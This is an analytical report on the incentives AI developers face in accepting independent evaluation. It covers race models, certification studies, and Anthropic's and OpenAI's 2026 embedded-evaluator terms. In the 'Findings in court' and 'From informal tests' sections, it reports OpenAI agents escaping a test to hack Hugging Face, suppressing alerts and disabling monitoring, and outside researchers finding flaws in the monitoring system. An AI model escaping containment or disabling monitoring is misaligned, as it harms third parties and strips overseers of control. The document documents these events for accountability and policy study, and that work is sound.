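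In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the best performer always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a race between two states by adding a "decisiveness" parameter, which sets how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. The laggard may well win by luck if decisiveness is low, and the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' if decisiveness is unlimited.

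When capabilities are public knowledge, states compete less and take more care if they learn they are far apart, but cut back on safety if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness, the degree to which a performance lead improves the chance of winning, is high. In their main numerical example, that threshold is 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. Knowing nobody's capability is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

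A strong developer's decision could depend on the size of its lead. With unlimited decisiveness and an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can take full precautions and still win. One that is only 0.1 ahead takes precautions at a level of about 0.11 and probably causes a disaster. A developer with a wide lead therefore has reason to prove it, while one with a narrow lead may prefer that its rival not know how narrow the lead is.

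Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the second case with the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. After the launch he made it urgent, and the United States put a satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

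The models greatly simplify competition between AI companies. Their participants run one race for one prize with fixed capabilities, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and share the market. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a technology builds on an existing one. This describes successive AI systems fairly well, and high decisiveness would make public knowledge of capabilities more dangerous. They also find that risk rises when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, as any AI developer's can. In the public case, however, both sides know each other's capability, whereas a developer that accepts an evaluation alone informs its rivals without learning anything about them.

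An audit may also reveal what rivals are doing, which can matter more than how capable they are. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that earn more as their own technology advances, but each advance raises the risk of a shared disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if its rivals did. But if firms can't monitor one another properly, each keeps going in the hope that the others will quit first. A strong developer that would like to slow down may therefore accept an audit that can verify a pause, provided its rivals accept one too.

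### Findings in court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the behaviour of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In July, agents in an OpenAI test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that the suit is the first by a state over such cyberattacks.

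California is suing OpenAI for court orders to change its practices, for any profits from the alleged misconduct, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this count is self-reported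 and does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Evaluators' findings are much less visible in the case. Bonta's announcement names no outside evaluator, although he credits OpenAI and unnamed "third parties" with identifying further attacks. The state's allegation that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack may have come from METR, which gave the same figure in its independent investigation in August. But OpenAI published its own report on the attack the same day, so the state may not have relied on METR. In its defence, OpenAI has pointed to an independent report that it commissioned and published.

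The suit is therefore better evidence that a developer's own disclosures can be used in court than that an evaluator's can. But an evaluator's report could be used in the same way. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", and a written warning from an outside expert would help prove such knowledge. A report could also help a developer show that it took reasonable care, especially if it acted on the findings.

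Refusing outside evaluation only partly protects a developer from scrutiny. In California's complaint against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta objects that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, in which both sides must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

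A court can demand a developer's private evaluation results if they exist, so legal risk may do more to discourage developers from running evaluations than to make them keep the results secret. But ignorance is not a safe defence, because Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the conditions for making audits common.

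## Why would a developer with weak capabilities accept or refuse?

A developer well behind the leaders has fewer methods worth stealing and is less likely to cross a danger threshold, so it lacks two of a strong developer's main reasons to refuse an evaluation. Its decision depends more on what outsiders already believe about its capabilities, because a low score does little harm unless customers expected a high one.

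### Overrated, correctly rated or unsure

On the earlier 0-to-100 scale, customers pay a developer whatever they believe its score to be. Suppose a developer's true score is 35, but its announcements have led customers to believe it is 55. A trusted independent test would reduce what customers pay by 20, and the developer would also have to pay the test fee, so it avoids the test. It may still publish many benchmark results that it produced and selected itself. Under the unravelling argument, customers would infer from its refusal that its score is low, but many audiences don't ask why a result is missing.

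If customers already rate the developer at 35, a test that confirms the figure doesn't hurt its reputation for capability and may help it in other ways. Customers who don't need the best model still want a supplier that protects their data and reports faults honestly, and an outside certificate can provide evidence of both. A low score on dangerous tasks also supports a claim that the model is safe to release. It is less clear that weak developers accept tests for this reason, because the same score puts off customers who want a capable model.

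Some developers don't know how good their models are. Their engineers may elicit capabilities poorly, or the training data may have included questions from a public benchmark, which raises the score without improving the model.

The terms of publication matter most to a developer that is unsure how well it will score. Suppose the developer and its customers both think its score is equally likely to be 20 or 60, so customers pay 40. If the evaluator must publish the score, the developer receives either 20 or 60, which still averages 40, and it has to pay the fee. It gains only if it can use the findings, for instance to fix faults. If it can withhold a bad result, and customers never learn that the test took place, it receives either 60 or 40, an average of 50 before the fee. If customers do know about the test, they assume a missing result was a 20, and the advantage disappears. An unsure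 developer therefore has reason to prefer a confidential, unannounced test.

### The price of proof for a small company

Much of an evaluation's cost is the same for large and small developers. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimated for their most basic audit, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend 3–6% of it, while one with $10 billion would spend less than 0.01%.

In the earlier example with a cost of disclosure, developers proved their scores only if they scored above twice that cost, measured in points. Suppose an audit costs $500,000. If each point of perceived capability is worth $1 million to a large developer, the audit costs the equivalent of half a point, and every large developer that scores above 1 will pay for an audit. If a point is worth only $20,000 to a small developer, the audit costs the equivalent of 25 points, and the cut-off rises to 50. Half of the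 small developers would then stay silent, and customers couldn't tell the mediocre ones from the bad ones.

### Endorsements that attract the wrong applicants

A cheap endorsement with lax checks may appeal most to companies with something to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for it among websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. He classified about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up for email, installed downloads and recorded the resulting spam and spyware.

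Of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones, but 0.17% of trustworthy sites held this seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. The association remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests.

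TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves. Its rival BBBOnLine charged nearly as much but vetted applicants in more detail. Only 3 of BBBOnLine's 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. Its strictness hurt its business. BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applications and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined.

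Users should eventually learn to ignore worthless seals, but Edelman suggests that some learn slowly, so the good reputation of a certifier's first members benefits the worse ones that follow. He found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006, though he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed, that every certified site had to make changes before certification, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It also said that one of the four offenders Edelman had named was never certified and had appeared on its customer list by mistake. SiteAdvisor did penalise conduct that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as heavy emailing, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.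 But two of the other three sites had left the programme by the time of the reply, and a commenter writing for TRUSTe credited Edelman with their removal.

The chemical industry provides a larger test. After the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India and other damaging events, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that all its members had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association expelled nobody for falling short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount predicted from the facility's size and sector.

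Firms that polluted more than their sector's norm were more likely to take part. They may have joined to deflect criticism, or because dirty firms have the most to learn from their peers. But King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. In one analysis, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or facilities. Larger and better-known firms also joined more often. King and Lenox attribute this to the reputation such firms had at stake, but fixed costs that deterred small firms could also explain it.

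Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, considered the earlier estimates unreliable, partly because few plants changed their membership status and the data on output were poor. They compared members' plants with statistically equivalent non-members' plants, in a sample of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership still did not reduce pollution intensity, and in several versions of the analysis it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%. The industry had by then changed the scheme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman replied by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

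These studies concern bad conduct, but a developer with weak models may be honest and careful. A website or chemical company could also earn the endorsement by describing its practices favourably without changing them, whereas a developer's written statements can't help a weak model solve hard problems in a capability test. The evidence therefore applies most directly to audits of a developer's practices, especially basic ones in which auditors accept written statements without checking them.

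Tests for dangerous abilities are easier to game because a low score is reassuring. A developer that wants a lenient endorsement of safety could hire an evaluator that puts little effort into eliciting those abilities.

### When the developer cannot refuse

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately, modify it and remove its safeguards, so the developer can't block an evaluator, limit the evaluator's time or review the report. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, and evaluations of them provide most of the evidence on developers that are behind the frontier but didn't choose to be evaluated.

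In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's evaluator, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. When tested with a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. That November, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model yet but behind the US leaders.

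The clearest comparison with a developer's own claims came in May 2026. DeepSeek's data put its V4 Pro model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap between the two assessments came largely from the choice of tests:

| Test | In DeepSeek's report? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
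|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (unpublished software tasks) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | No | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and combined the scores using a method from educational testing. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and estimates both from which tasks each model solved or failed. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A gap of 200 points triples the odds of success, so Opus 4.6 should solve about three quarters of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

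CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result, so the company's published figures weren't necessarily false. DeepSeek may have knowingly picked flattering tests, or its own staff may have overestimated its models because of public benchmarks. Outsiders can't tell a developer that knows it is overrated from one that is unsure of its own capabilities.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reported a narrower gap in cyber capabilities. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the leaders even when it was released. UK AISI put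 the overall lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, shows how much a developer's rank depends on the test. It placed third in the world on a general index in July 2026 and fell to ninth as newer models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the leaders at hacking. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never achieved full control of the program, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20. The institutes tested K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights, and their report does not indicate whether Moonshot cooperated.

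Low scores would have given Moonshot little basis for claiming that K3 was safe, because a weaker model that helps anyone who asks may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and it completed the whole simulated network attack in one run out of ten.

### Are the evaluators fair?

Evaluators who work without the developer may underestimate what a model can do. UK AISI concedes that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to optimise their performance. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their tests on K3, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark. They also switched off the US models' safeguards, which is the right way to compare maximum ability but doesn't show what ordinary customers can use. A developer that expects to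 be evaluated anyway may therefore do better to cooperate, since its engineers know how to get the best performance from the model.

Neutrality is harder to establish. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and a government plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it released its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the label "adversary AI". Better results may not help Chinese developers in Washington. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models pose greater risks as they become more capable, and that ordinary evaluations may miss some of their flaws.

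The results look less partisan than the announcements. CAISI reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. Estimates from outside government also show a lag, though they cover different models and dates. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's estimate of three to six months for open models in general, and the research group Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

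Even a published result may not correct an inflated reputation. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that Americans have kept describing China as "catching up" through a year of evaluations that consistently put its models behind. Many suspect that benchmarks miss a hidden Chinese advantage. Qian is writing about rivalry between countries, but an overrated company could benefit from the same suspicion.

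## What terms have AI developers accepted so far?

A developer that publishes its models' weights has little leverage over evaluators, because anyone can run the models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, so outsiders who want to see more than the public product must accept the company's terms. Both companies negotiated new terms in the second half of 2026, and the evaluators have published enough of them to show what each company conceded.

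### From informal tests to the Hugging Face breach

METR evaluated GPT-4 and Claude with their developers' cooperation in March 2023. METR's *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes such work as informal pilots without formal access commitments. In 2024 OpenAI offered the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs on its o3 model, and that assessors had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. METR complained that it had little time with o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Also in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents and interviews with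 key employees for a review of a pilot risk report. But outsiders still often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers arise while a company is training a model or using it internally.

Early in 2026, four developers accepted a broader examination. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. In return, each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR (2026) still criticised Anthropic publicly in May, judging that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support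 its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and poorly framed.

In July, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI initially gave METR and Redwood Research two days to investigate. According to Reuters, the investigation eventually took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that only three researchers did the work, and that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

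OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that some decisions reflected their worry that a harsh report would deter other developers from inviting evaluators in after an accident. No contract required this, so it would not appear in the formal terms.

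A second exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. The researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed them in its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while only a broad summary was made public. METR and Redwood had agreed not to independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

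### Pledges, a letter and an accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

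On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly for now, although it thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

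On the same day more than 100 researchers, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The number later passed 200. The letter asks developers for five things:

- They should use independent evaluators that keep full editorial control. A developer should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings.
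- They should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
- They should let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be quick and should protect only critical interests, which include intellectual property, security and privacy.
- They should protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that survives an unwelcome result.
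- They should give evaluators the access that their own highly privileged employees have, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Accenture, which the letter doesn't mention, does not meet the letter's first condition. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, and nothing suggests that its evaluation fee depends on what it finds. Still, Accenture could lose a sales partnership as well as the fee after a damaging report.

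Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because it has links to people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. The lack of such funding answers the objection to Accenture, but not one about friendships and shared opinions in a small field.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump has called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, who would choose the reviewers or what they could publish, so each company still had to settle these matters with its evaluators.

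### The dispute over publication

The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The companies feared that evaluators who had worked inside one company would take its secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time.

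Some contracts that developers already use forbid evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are ordinary in the technology industry, where suppliers rarely have any reason to publish, but evaluators do. Another person who had dealt with the companies said the two sides keep clashing because the facts a developer regards as its most valuable secrets can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

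Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides had built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

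One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position in some of the talks had softened by 8 October. Reuters had not yet published its story, so publication can't have caused the change, although the companies may have known that reporters were asking questions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information on the public's behalf and report reasoned conclusions.

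Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and may move up afterwards. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Only METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. In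 the same article, the company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can end the arrangement.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations with separate tasks. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies model behaviour, will check the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for faults such as deception. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training.

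The table compares the two companies' terms. A dash marks a term that is unclear.

| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Systems open | Contact with employees | Redactions and right to describe limits | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | — | Material for one narrow question | — | Anthropic must approve publication | — |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | — | More information than tier 1 | — | Redactions but no veto; evaluators may dispute redactions publicly | — |
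| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Six people; end date — | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share freely | Narrow redactions but no veto; METR may describe its limits and dispute redactions | METR takes no payment |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and records of training runs | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable; Apollo may describe its limits | — |
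| OpenAI and METR | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | — | OpenAI may remove confidential information; right to describe limits — | METR takes no payment |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety cases | Staff whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI may remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models; Transluce may report refused requests | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
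| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | "Deep access" to models and systems | — | OpenAI may remove confidential information; right to describe limits — | — |

Anthropic's top tier gives evaluators general access to the company's systems, with listed exceptions, whereas OpenAI's agreements list what evaluators may see. The difference matters most for problems that nobody has thought of. If METR's staff at Anthropic hear about an unexpected incident, they can look into it as part of their ordinary work. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, so Apollo would probably have to ask for more access to investigate such an incident.

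*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a term that bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish testimony, which is often the only evidence for things that nobody wrote down. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how that limits its conclusions.

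The most consequential restriction on publication is in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids publishing any results about such models. Any published findings will therefore cover only released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent. However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes directly to that committee.

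### The first reports from inside

Two reports that METR published on 5 November come closest to showing how embedded evaluation works in practice. They came from an earlier agreement with Anthropic, not from the tiered programme. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and AI use.

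The main question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR used models from all developers instead, the estimate was 1.4 times. METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier rate, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

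Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that the public must therefore trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, on a question where researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the data.

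Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. His argument is reasonable, but it would justify withholding nearly anything that makes a developer strong.

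The October agreement allows Anthropic only narrowly defined redactions, so a later report may show more. But the protected categories include details of model architecture, and it is unclear how much of the evidence removed in November would fall under them.

METR's second report shows that access can be useful even when the evidence stays private. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers. In its *Review of the "Risks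 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Grossman's sceptical buyers would have correctly taken Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean just under two, as anyone worried about rapid acceleration should. Few readers are that suspicious, and even a suspicious reader couldn't have known about the private doubts. METR could confirm that reading without publishing the figures behind it.

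### The charge that OpenAI fell short

Many safety researchers compared OpenAI's November announcement with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give an employee with a complaint about the company good reason not to call.

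The evaluators' own descriptions support much of the criticism. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones quotes, that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

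OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of the programme as a set of pilots, but it doesn't answer the narrower charge that the pilots are not what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and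 did not mention the much stronger September pledge.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who later said they were worried that it was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI defended its pilots, but the report includes no explanation from OpenAI for the dismissals. The employees' account shows that people close to the earlier investigation distrusted the new terms, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed them for their views on evaluators.

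### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

No other large developer appears to have announced an embedded team by late November. Google and Meta took part in METR's exercise early in the year, so both had already let outsiders test internal models and see confidential information. Apollo Research also assessed Meta's Muse Spark model in May 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. xAI has done less. It has given METR access to its models and free use of them, but METR lists no evaluation report on an xAI model. All three companies signed the White House accord, which they can fulfil with almost any kind of review.

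Chinese developers are not part of the accord. Outsiders can test these developers' open-weight models without permission, but the weights don't help answer the questions that embedded evaluators study, such as what happened during training or how a company supervises the agents it uses internally. Outsiders know less about DeepSeek than about Anthropic on those questions.

### What the terms suggest about incentives

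Anthropic and OpenAI have been more willing to give up control over conclusions than over evidence. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and OpenAI has promised Apollo not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but both companies have kept the right to remove confidential details. We would expect this from strong developers that mainly fear rivals learning their methods. OpenAI's protocols also include cool-off periods, which suggests a similar worry about what evaluators will remember. These terms also suit a strong developer because they let evaluators publicise its progress while revealing little about its methods. Investors and customers could learn from METR's November report that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, but competitors could learn very little about how. The finding also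 embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, so the company can't have expected only benefits from it.

Fear of leaks explains less well why OpenAI lets evaluators talk only to employees on an approved list. A company can let evaluators talk to anyone and still redact their report, as Anthropic does with METR. Limiting the conversations restricts what evaluators learn as well as what they publish. The terms are consistent with two motives. OpenAI may trust redaction less, since evaluators would still remember what they heard, or it may want to avoid surprises while it faces lawsuits that quote its own disclosures.

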